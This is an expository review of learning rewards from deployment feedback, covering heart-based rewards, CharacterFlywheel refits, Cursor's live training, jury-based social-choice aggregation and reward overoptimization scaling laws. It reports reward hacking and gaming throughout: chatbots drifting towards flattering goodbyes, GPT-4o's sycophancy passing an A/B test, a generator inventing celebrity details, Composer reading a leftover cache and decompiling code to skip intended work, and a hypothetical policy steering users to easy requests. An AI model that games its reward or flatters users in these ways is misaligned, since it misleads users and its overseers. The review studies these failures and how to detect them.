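The chatbot changed mostly in manner. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. P[Love] also penalized some proper refusals and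 was poor at telling factual replies from nonfactual ones. Han and colleagues recommend using it to screen releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

The difficulty is that the absence of a heart is not a judgment. A simple way to write the chance of a heart is

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user taps the heart, given that they like it).

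Suppose 60% of users like a warm goodbye, and one in 200 of them taps the heart. Suppose 90% like a correct answer about taxes, but only one in 1,800 of them taps it. The goodbye gets six times as many hearts per reply, although fewer people like it. A reward model trained on hearts would rank the goodbye above the tax answer, and more data would only reinforce that error.

Developers can try to estimate the two factors separately. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method that allows for silent approval and for differences in how readily people react to different replies. Changing it to treat silence as disapproval lowered its R², a measure of fit, from 0.79 to 0.68 on the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Changing it to treat every reply as equally likely to draw a reaction lowered R² by 12.8% on that dataset and by 29.8% on another,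 HelpSteer.

### Refitting the reward in CharacterFlywheel

Meta's work on character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger comes closest to repeatedly refitting a learned reward. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after, with the later ones three to six weeks apart. After each deployment, the team sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. Trained annotators then compared how engaging alternative replies were, and the team trained the main reward model on these comparisons. Smaller models predicted users' own reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

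Each refit added the newest batch of comparisons to all the earlier ones. The September 2024 reward model predicted 72.5% of choices correctly on September's batch, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches, through December. The December model reached 74.2% on both December's batch and September's, so training on the new data did not reduce accuracy on the old. Comparisons that annotators made during their own chats with a character were harder to predict. On these, the September model's accuracy was 60.8% for September's batch and 50% to 51%, about chance, for the later ones.

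This is good evidence that a reward model can go out of date within weeks, but much weaker evidence that people's preferences had changed. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, but the prompts and the chatbot's replies kept changing, and the annotators may have too.

The chatbots mostly improved on Meta's measures of engagement breadth and depth. Of the eight versions after launch, four raised both, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, in different versions. Engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, and a lonely person who chats for longer may be no better off.

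Version 12 failed, with flat breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. Before release, the reward model had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, the highest such win rate of any version, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

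There is little evidence for that limit. Version 11 was one of the most successful versions, with a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic. Version 14 also did well at 68.1%, which is above the new limit, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it. The gap in win rate between user and internal traffic separates the cases better. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But a rule based on this gap would still be a guess, because it would rest on one failure.

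The team also gave up on using predicted user reactions as a direct training reward, citing version 12 and several biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
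- A user who was already pleased by earlier turns may approve of a mediocre reply.

Nie and colleagues imply, without quite stating it, that version 12 had trained on such predictions.

They still use two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for continued conversation, to help rank samples. The system draws several replies to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the policy to imitate it. This limits the damage from a biased predictor. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are gushing farewells and the predictor always prefers them. Choosing the best of four replies can raise their share to about 4%, because 96% of the sets contain no farewell. Direct optimization has no such limit, and if farewells had a reward lead of 1 over everything else, the exact solution at λ = 0.1 would raise their share from 1% to over 99%.

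However, the ceiling applies only to a single round. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four replies, but they repeated this over thousands of training steps, and goodbyes still became more common.

*PushGen* (2025) describes a similar choice for a quite different product, a system that writes push notifications for videos. Notifications that mention a celebrity or a specific number get far more clicks, so training the generator directly on a click-based reward can teach it to invent such details. The team uses its reward model to choose between finished notifications and has put off reinforcement learning.

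### What each system updates

All four systems learn from deployment, but they update different things.

| System | Judgments | What turns them into a reward | What changes, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Users accept or reject suggestions | A hand-written rule | The policy, every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Reward rules that staff revise when they find a fault | The policy, as often as every five hours |
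| Meta's Love experiment | Hearts from users | A reward model trained once | The policy, in three versions trained against the same reward model |
| CharacterFlywheel | Annotators' comparisons on recent conversations, with some help from user reactions | A reward model refitted on each new batch | The reward model and the policy, every three to six weeks |

None of these systems refits a learned reward model on users' reactions within hours. Cursor updates that quickly, but its engineers set the reward for each reaction. CharacterFlywheel refits a learned reward model, but its main reward comes from trained annotators, and the team evaluates each version before release. Its approach is close to what supporters of a fixed reward already recommend, with shorter gaps between releases.

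### Which reward hacks would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, is a bigger risk in live training, but they argue that it is also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument works when the hack leaves the user visibly worse off.

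A broken tool call leaves the user's task undone, and a chatbot that answers Hindi in English is a similar failure. Nie and colleagues found the language fault in live traffic and traced part of it to a reward model biased towards English replies. After they collected extra comparisons and adjusted the training data, the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Live use had exposed an error in the reward itself, which is the best case for Cursor's view.

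Even an obvious failure has to reach the developer to affect the reward. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so the reward didn't reflect users' frustration with them. The needless clarifying questions were harder to spot because any one of them might look sensible. Staff could see the problem in the overall editing rate, which individual users had no access to.

Monitoring of this kind also works in simulations. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, Cursor found that the model had recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, the model had decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Automated monitoring tools helped the company catch both cases without involving users.

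Users are least likely to report a hack they enjoy. Flattery, for example, got through an A/B test in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users can also heart a cheerful reply that contains a false claim, or click on an invented celebrity. In these cases, the model has learned to exploit users' reactions, so collecting more of them gives the developer no warning.

Other hacks may neither annoy nor please anyone. Li invents an example in which two models draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the old one. The new model's routine drafts are so good that users trust it with harder work. In the second round, eight in nine of its requests are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old model, so its overall success rate is 72.2%, below the old model's 83.3%.

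On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would gain 4.4 points, but the harder mix lowers its result by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 behind after rounding. An A/B test that counts usable drafts would therefore reject the better model.

A policy trained on such a count could exploit the same effect in reverse by steering people towards easy requests. For instance, it could end each answer by offering a simple follow-up task, which each user would see as a polite suggestion. Li's argument is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens in deployed systems, but developers can check for it by reporting success separately for each type of request and watching whether the mix of requests changes after an update.

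Users also miss faults that take time to appear. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents working on longer tasks will get rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. If a programmer keeps an edit with a security hole that surfaces three months later, the live loop will already have counted the edit as a success and trained on it many times.

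## The case for modelling raters separately and combining them by an explicit rule

However often a developer refits the reward, the result is usually one score that merges all the raters' judgments. When raters disagree, that score has to favor some of them over others. Advocates of separate rater models argue that any such merging amounts to a voting rule, and that nobody chose the one in a pooled reward. They want developers to model each rater separately, then combine the models by a rule that outsiders can read and dispute.

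Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks outputs as the Borda count would. This voting rule gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Some developers first clean the data by replacing the conflicting labels on each pair with the majority's choice. That step changes the implicit voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority.

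### Same ballots, different winners

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call pooling a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to combine preferences. They use an example of 23 voters ranking three options to show how much the choice of rule can matter.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
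| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a top ranking and one for a middle ranking. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, with six. Four of C's voters move to A and two to B, so A wins 12 to 11.

Ranked Pairs compares the options two at a time. Here, majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

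A better rule would not remove the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, every rule except dictatorship lacks at least one of four properties: it handles every possible set of ballots, produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks A against B using only people's views of A and B. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, propose using properties like these as a vocabulary for auditing learned systems. An auditor could then check which of them a given reward model lacks.

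Pooling also loses information that no later rule can recover, because a mild preference shared by everyone and a sharp division between two camps can produce the same totals. A developer would probably want a compromise answer only if people were strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of opinions. This requires the dataset to record which comparisons came from the same person.

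### What a pluralistic system would do

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. Suppose 30% of a population say eating meat is wrong and 70% say it isn't.

- An Overton-pluralistic model lays out every reasonable position in its answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
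- A steerable model answers from a requested perspective, such as a vegan's or a cattle farmer's.
- A distributionally pluralistic model answers no in 70% of conversations and yes in 30%.

Listing every position can give a fringe view false balance, and steering towards a broad group can turn its members into a stereotype. Matching a population's distribution of opinions makes sense for simulating a survey, but it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Researchers have begun to train models for these goals directly. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of separate community models.

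Sometimes a system has to make one decision for everybody, such as whether to delete a comment. For these cases Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury whose members each assign an answer a value, and a welfare function that combines the values. One family of such functions is

w(α) = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where jᵢ is the value to juror i and n the number of jurors. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the worst-off jurors count for more, until only the lowest value matters. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

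Suppose nine jurors rate one answer 10 and the tenth rates it 1, while all ten rate another answer 7. The first answer wins by 9.1 to 7 at α = 0 and by 7.9 to 7 at α = 1, but loses by 5.3 to 7 at α = 2. A developer who publishes α therefore tells the public how much a minority's dislike counts.

Bradley–Terry rewards don't supply the values this formula needs, because they have no natural zero. Adding a constant to one juror's scores can change the winner whenever α is above zero, and doubling them can change it even at α = 0. Having jurors rank the answers avoids both problems, but a mild preference then counts as much as a strong one.

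### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system of this kind for detecting toxic comments. In its dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4, with five raters per comment. Raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

A neural network predicts how each of these people would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater reported belonging to. An operator then specifies what kinds of people should fill a jury's twelve seats, for instance six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision, which can help anyone who wants to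 contest it.

On new comments, the network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. Those of a standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, were off by 0.90. Predictions from a version that knew the raters' groups but not their identities were off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Using one model per demographic group would have lost most of the improvement. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

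Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyze reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the original raters more than usual. Some of those reversals may have come from the more accurate rater models rather than the juries' makeup, because the comparison changed both. Testing a jury with the same makeup as the original raters would have separated the two effects. Nobody asked the communities whether they preferred the new decisions.

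### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Jury learning models people as they were when they rated the comments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines separate rater models with regular updating to avoid value lock-in, in which a widely used AI system holds a society to values the society would otherwise have outgrown.

The developer first collects comparisons from many raters, recording who made each one, and learns a small set of reward components that all raters share. The reward model for rater n is a weighted sum of them:

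rₙ(x, y) = wₙ₁v₁(x, y) + wₙ₂v₂(x, y) + … + wₙₖvₖ(x, y),

where v₁ to vₖ are the K components and the weights w describe this rater alone. One rater may give a positive weight to a component that another weights negatively.

When a user asks something, the policy generates several candidate answers. Each rater model on the jury ranks them, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the user sees the winner. The jury selects among the policy's answers without retraining the policy, so changing the jury's members takes effect immediately.

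In Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, as values change, the developer asks new people to judge a small selection of the original comparisons. The components stay fixed, so fitting a new rater means estimating only K weights. This takes far less data than fitting a new reward model, though it doesn't show how reliable the estimates are. The weights are also few enough for a reviewer to read as a table of numbers.

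### The simulated juries

Freedman's demonstration used invented raters instead of real ones. The components were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set these by hand instead of learning them from comparisons, then created groups of raters for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by choosing typical weights for each. Three-quarters of the 16th-century group are "traditionalists", who weight authority at 1.2 and equality at −1.0. Most of the 21st-century group are "progressives", who weight authority at −0.4 and equality at 1.2. Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's language models, wrote the answers, and two fresh copies of it scored each answer on the six concerns.

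Freedman estimated each simulated rater's weights from the 20 comparisons that rater made. The estimated weights ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true weights. Juries of 30 raters then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under plurality (the answer with the most first choices wins), instant runoff, Borda and Copeland.

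When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When ten came from each century, the rules agreed in one of three cases. On women's rights, mixed juries using plurality or instant runoff most often elected an answer that refused women the vote. Those using Borda or Copeland most often elected one that proposed giving the vote to women who had done war work. Under any single rule, the leading answer won only 55% to 67% of the draws, so the choice of jurors mattered too.

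The detailed results cast some doubt on Freedman's suggestion that the rule may matter more when a jury is diverse. All four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century jurors, even though those jurors' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08 or 0.09 with one another, close to the 0.01 to 0.06 for the mixed juries. The rules split on two of the three questions for the 21st-century jurors, who were much more alike, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50.

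The pattern of disagreement seems to matter as well as the amount. A typical simulated progressive scores a fierce denunciation of the witch trials at 5.6 and a milder objection at 5.2, while a typical simulated conservative scores them at −2.0 and 0.2. Plurality, which counts only first choices, usually elected the denunciation. Borda, which also gives credit for lower rankings, elected the milder answer in 98% of draws.

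Freedman favors instant runoff because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and near-duplicates don't affect its result, though they can affect Borda's. Suppose three of five jurors prefer A to B, so A wins. The policy then generates a paraphrase of B that every juror ranks just below B. The Borda scores become 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for the paraphrase, so B wins even though no juror has changed their preference between A and B. Halpern and colleagues report that pooled Bradley–Terry rewards have the same weakness.

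### How closely a jury can follow a changing population

Freedman also proposes a sliding-window jury, which recruits N new raters each period and drops them after W periods. The jury's average distance from the current population has a calculable upper limit.

Doubling all of a juror's weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so the vote depends only on the direction of the weights. Their overall size acts as the choice sharpness β. If fatigue halved a rater's β and changed nothing else, the rater's true ranking would stay the same, but noisier choices would make it harder to estimate.

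A population is then a spread of directions, each represented as an arrow of length 1. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that the arrows of one must move to match the other. It can't exceed 2. If the population moves by at most δ per period, then

distance from jury to current population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (W − 1)δ/2.

Estimation error is the average gap between jurors' fitted and true directions. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors represent the whole populations they came from. The last term, staleness, arises because some jurors come from earlier populations. The newest jurors come from the current population, the previous intake from one that may be δ away, and the oldest from one that may be (W − 1)δ away, so the average distance may be (W − 1)δ/2. Freedman's proof adds the three errors because the direct distance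 between two populations is never greater than the distance through others.

With δ = 0.02, staleness is at most 0.09 for a window of ten periods and 0.01 for a window of two. But if 30 raters join each period, the shorter window holds only 60 jurors instead of 300. With six components, Freedman expects sampling error to fall slightly more slowly than the inverse fifth root of jury size. If the rate were exactly the inverse fifth root, a jury of 60 would have about 1.38 times the sampling error of a jury of 300, and the shorter window would give the tighter bound only if the larger jury's sampling error were below about 0.21.

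The bound is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of δ, and an election or a war could move opinion much further in one period than in the ten before it. The bound also limits the distance between populations but not the chance of a wrong winner, since a small shift can change the result of a close vote. If the new raters share a bias caused by fatigue or confusing instructions, that bias becomes part of the estimation error, and collecting more comparisons from the same tired raters would not remove it.

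### What fixed components cannot express

Freedman's bound compares only directions that the fixed components can represent. Two answers can have identical scores on all K components even though one reveals a stranger's medical history. Every juror model must then rate them equally, whatever its weights. If the public comes to care about medical privacy, the jury will still rate the two answers equally, even if the developer recruits thousands of new raters who all object to the disclosure. All three error terms can be close to zero when this happens.

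The witchcraft question hints at the problem. Under all four rules, the simulated 20th-century juries most often elected an answer that called prosecuting witches the magistrate's "plain duty". Hardly anyone would take that for 20th-century opinion. Freedman chose the weights by hand and acknowledges that they largely determine the winner in a homogeneous group. But the six components also can't represent the factual belief that witchcraft doesn't work, which is a large part of why the trials ended.

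The demonstration couldn't test how well the method works when a component is missing, because the simulated raters' true preferences used the same six components. With real raters, a developer could set aside some of each new person's comparisons and check how well the fitted weights predict them. If accuracy falls from one group of new raters to the next, the components may have become inadequate, though careless rating would have a similar effect. The remedy is to learn new components from a large new dataset, which is the expensive step the method was designed to avoid, and the developer would again have to decide how often to do it.

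### The cost of a vote

Running a large neural network separately for every juror would be slow. With 30 jurors and ten candidate answers, it would take 300 evaluations per question. Shared components reduce this to ten, one per candidate, because the jurors differ only in how they weight the same K scores. Most of the remaining computation goes into generating ten answers when only one is shown.

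Building jurors from shared components weakens another of the method's claimed advantages. Freedman argues that a diverse jury would be harder for a policy to exploit than a single reward model, because the other jurors would dilute any one juror's flaws. But if a shared component overrates confident answers, every juror that gives it a positive weight inherits the error, so thirty jurors built from six components provide far fewer than thirty independent checks.

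### Who chooses the jury, the rule and the limits

The operator of a jury system can exclude a group that ought to be heard or include people whose views are harmful. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a platform might blame an unpopular decision on its jury. Freedman warns that the appearance of democracy could hide unrepresentative results. Advocates can reply that pooled data also has a jury, made up of its annotators. In the toxicity dataset, they were 74% white, and no one had chosen them to serve as a jury.

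Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers draw members by lot to represent a whole population, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the jury's makeup and let outsiders experiment with alternatives. Publishing these choices afterwards is not enough, because a developer with Freedman's mixed jury could try all four rules and announce the one that elects the answer it prefers. Committing to the rule and the method of drawing jurors before voting starts would prevent this.

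Better representation can also put raters' privacy at risk. A developer who selects jurors by sexual orientation or religion has to store that information with a detailed model of each person's opinions, and an attacker might recover both.

Another objection is that some questions should not be put to a vote, such as whether to explain how to make a nerve agent. Sorensen and colleagues allow for top-down safety restrictions on which answers count as reasonable. In a jury system, the developer could remove forbidden answers before the jurors rank the rest.

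But such a filter can affect the result more than the jury does. Five of Freedman's ten answers on women's rights refuse women the same rights as men. If a developer removed them as discriminatory, even the 16th-century jury would have to choose an answer in favor of extending women's rights. Many people would welcome that result, but the developer would have decided it before the vote. OpenAI's Model Spec already separates hard limits from defaults that users can change, and a jury could plausibly set the defaults, but someone would still have to decide which questions fall under hard limits and which under defaults.

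## How soon a fixed reward model fails, and whether new human labels are the cure

A reward model can become inaccurate even if nobody changes their mind. Whether it represents one pooled public or a jury of separate raters, it learned from a particular set of outputs, and training then moves the policy's outputs away from that set. Supporters of live feedback see this as a reason to keep asking people, but if people's preferences haven't changed, their old judgments may contain enough information to correct the reward.

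### Why accuracy on old outputs doesn't carry over

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to explain why a reward model fails on outputs unlike those it learned from. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons because they contained more information. A reward model that has learned to favor length will predict those comparisons well. But a policy trained against it then writes longer and longer answers, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has become padding.

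Another error is present from the start. Treat the learned score as the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting outputs with high scores also selects outputs with lucky noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise in the learned reward has the same variance as the true reward, half the gain in learned reward is real. Noise of this kind makes the learned reward overstate progress, but a higher score still means a better output on average, so the noise can't explain why true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

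Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's outputs may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly must trade accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others. Even with unlimited data, training finds the trade-off that works best for the starting model's outputs, and a different one would suit the current policy. This argument doesn't apply to a reward model that could represent the preferences exactly, although such a model might need an enormous dataset to get the rare outputs right.

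### The curve for reinforcement learning

Measuring this decline with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

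For reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

R is the gain over the starting model, the logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. The gain falls back to zero at d = 12.2, and beyond that the policy is worse than the starting model. The learned reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

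A reward model of this kind fails after a certain amount of optimization, however many weeks that takes. The distance at which it fails is very sensitive to b. With a still at 1, the true reward peaks at d = 10.3 if b is 0.3 and at d = 2.7 if b is 0.5. Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so developers could train further against them. Policy size hardly affected the location of the peak, which was at almost the same KL distance for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

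Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may have no special meaning.

The gold reward is only a learned approximation of human judgment. If people choose answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score such answers highly, and the experimenters will count those scores as true reward.

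### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that threshold, more data helped, but they found no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, where the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

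σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is how far the policy may move in KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound works like a search for the best of many candidates. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so each further improvement requires many more draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and in this model they give no information about the others. Once the policy has found the best response in the data, increasing the KL distance gains nothing. When M is large, doubling the comparisons adds about log 2, or 0.7, to the useful KL distance.

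To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They then drew up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt, picked the one with the highest learned score, and found the number of draws that gave the best true reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that number, while a curve in log M explained 99.0% and a straight line in M only 57.1%. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the two larger reward models. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

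If the peak gain were proportional to √log M, going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons would raise it by about 3%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the exact percentage would differ, but extra comparisons from the same source clearly add little. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, and a trained policy can move much further from its starting point.

### Labeling the current policy's outputs

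The early remedy was to have people compare the policy's latest outputs. Anthropic did this roughly every week for its 2022 assistant, and Meta collected comparisons in successive batches for Llama 2 in 2023. New labels provide training data on the kinds of outputs the reward model has started to misjudge. If the policy has begun padding its answers, raters will see padded answers next to concise ones and can choose the latter.

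Gao and colleagues estimate what this could be worth. Suppose the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If every new model is as good around its own starting point as the first was, and the distances simply add up, the true reward becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With the earlier values and d = 4.5, four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. At d = 12.2, where the gain from a single reward model has fallen back to zero, four stages would give a gain of 6.8. All of the benefit comes through b, the term linked to unfamiliar outputs. The part of a that reflects selection on noise does not improve, because each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

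The formula follows from two assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test. It can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because reward would then grow without limit. It also doesn't separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. To make each new reward model as good as the first, the developer would presumably need a similar number of new comparisons each time, so four stages would use about four times as many labels as one.

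Anthropic's weekly updates made the data both larger and more recent, so comparing successive reward models can't separate the effect of size from that of recency. The same is true of the refits in Meta's CharacterFlywheel. A cleaner test would train two reward models on the same number of comparisons, one using only the starting model's outputs and the other including some from the current policy.

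If gains were roughly proportional to √log M, as in the formula of Aouad and colleagues, the growth of Anthropic's helpfulness data from 96,000 to 118,000 comparisons would by itself increase them by about 1%. A much larger improvement would suggest that the recent comparisons were more informative, though this reasoning applies a result about simulated labels to human ones.

### Reweighting old comparisons

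Ackermann and colleagues try to get the benefit of fresh labels without collecting any. Some old outputs resemble what the policy writes now, and others are things it would hardly ever write. Their method refits the reward model with more weight on the first kind. In the notation used earlier, it minimizes

− Σ w · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the weight of each comparison is

w = π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / (π₀(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x)).

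A comparison gets a weight of 100 if the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two outputs, and 0.25 if the policy is half as likely to write each. With enough data, the refitted reward model approaches the best compromise for the current policy.

The weighted refit can need a great deal of data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.01. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the refit has about as much information as 102 equally weighted comparisons, so a few unusual judgments can determine the reward. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

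Language makes this worse because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. If the policy becomes 10% more likely to write each token of two 50-token summaries, the weight for that pair is about 14,000. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, and also limited them with a second adjustment. The power alone would turn a weight of 10⁴³ into 1.1. The experiments thus used nearly equal weights, although the theory requires weights that differ greatly between comparisons.

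The reported gains are still substantial. One experiment trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a fixed reward, the gold reward model scored the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With the new method, that rate was 71.4% after two rounds and 73.6% after three, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 to 4 points.

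The reweighting may account for little of this, because the method also changes the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues measure it from the policy at the end of the previous round instead of the original model, on the grounds that the refitted reward is accurate there. They tested the changes separately in single runs:

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 59.6% |
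| The same, with the optimizer and value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| The same fixed reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point without changing the reward model gave 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-round version. The remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance. When the researchers varied the weight settings, the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. The three-round version has a larger advantage, but that result also comes from one run. Relaxing the ordinary KL penalty helped PPO too, but less than the full method did.

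The method needs the starting model's probability for every old output, which a developer may not have if the comparisons came from several models or from people's own writing. It also can't add information that the old comparisons lack. For example, reweighting them can't show what raters think of padding if no rater ever saw a padded answer.

### Letting the reward model read the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model a view of the policy's internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden states. Huang and colleagues found that these were more alike for answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. Their method, R2M, therefore scores an answer from the text x and y and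 the policy's last-layer hidden states h:

r(x, y, h).

A small added network extracts useful information from the hidden states h and mixes it with the reward model's summary of the text. The mixture gives most weight to the text at first and increasing weight to the hidden states as training goes on. After each policy update, the method adjusts only this network and the final scoring layer. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen, so the refit takes little enough compute to repeat at every step.

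The refit needs preference labels, and R2M generates them itself. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and the method treats the one with the highest score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. It then minimizes

(1 − α) · [− log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))] + α · H,

with α = 0.3. H is the entropy of the scores within the group, a measure of how evenly spread they are, so reducing it makes the reward model separate the answers more sharply.

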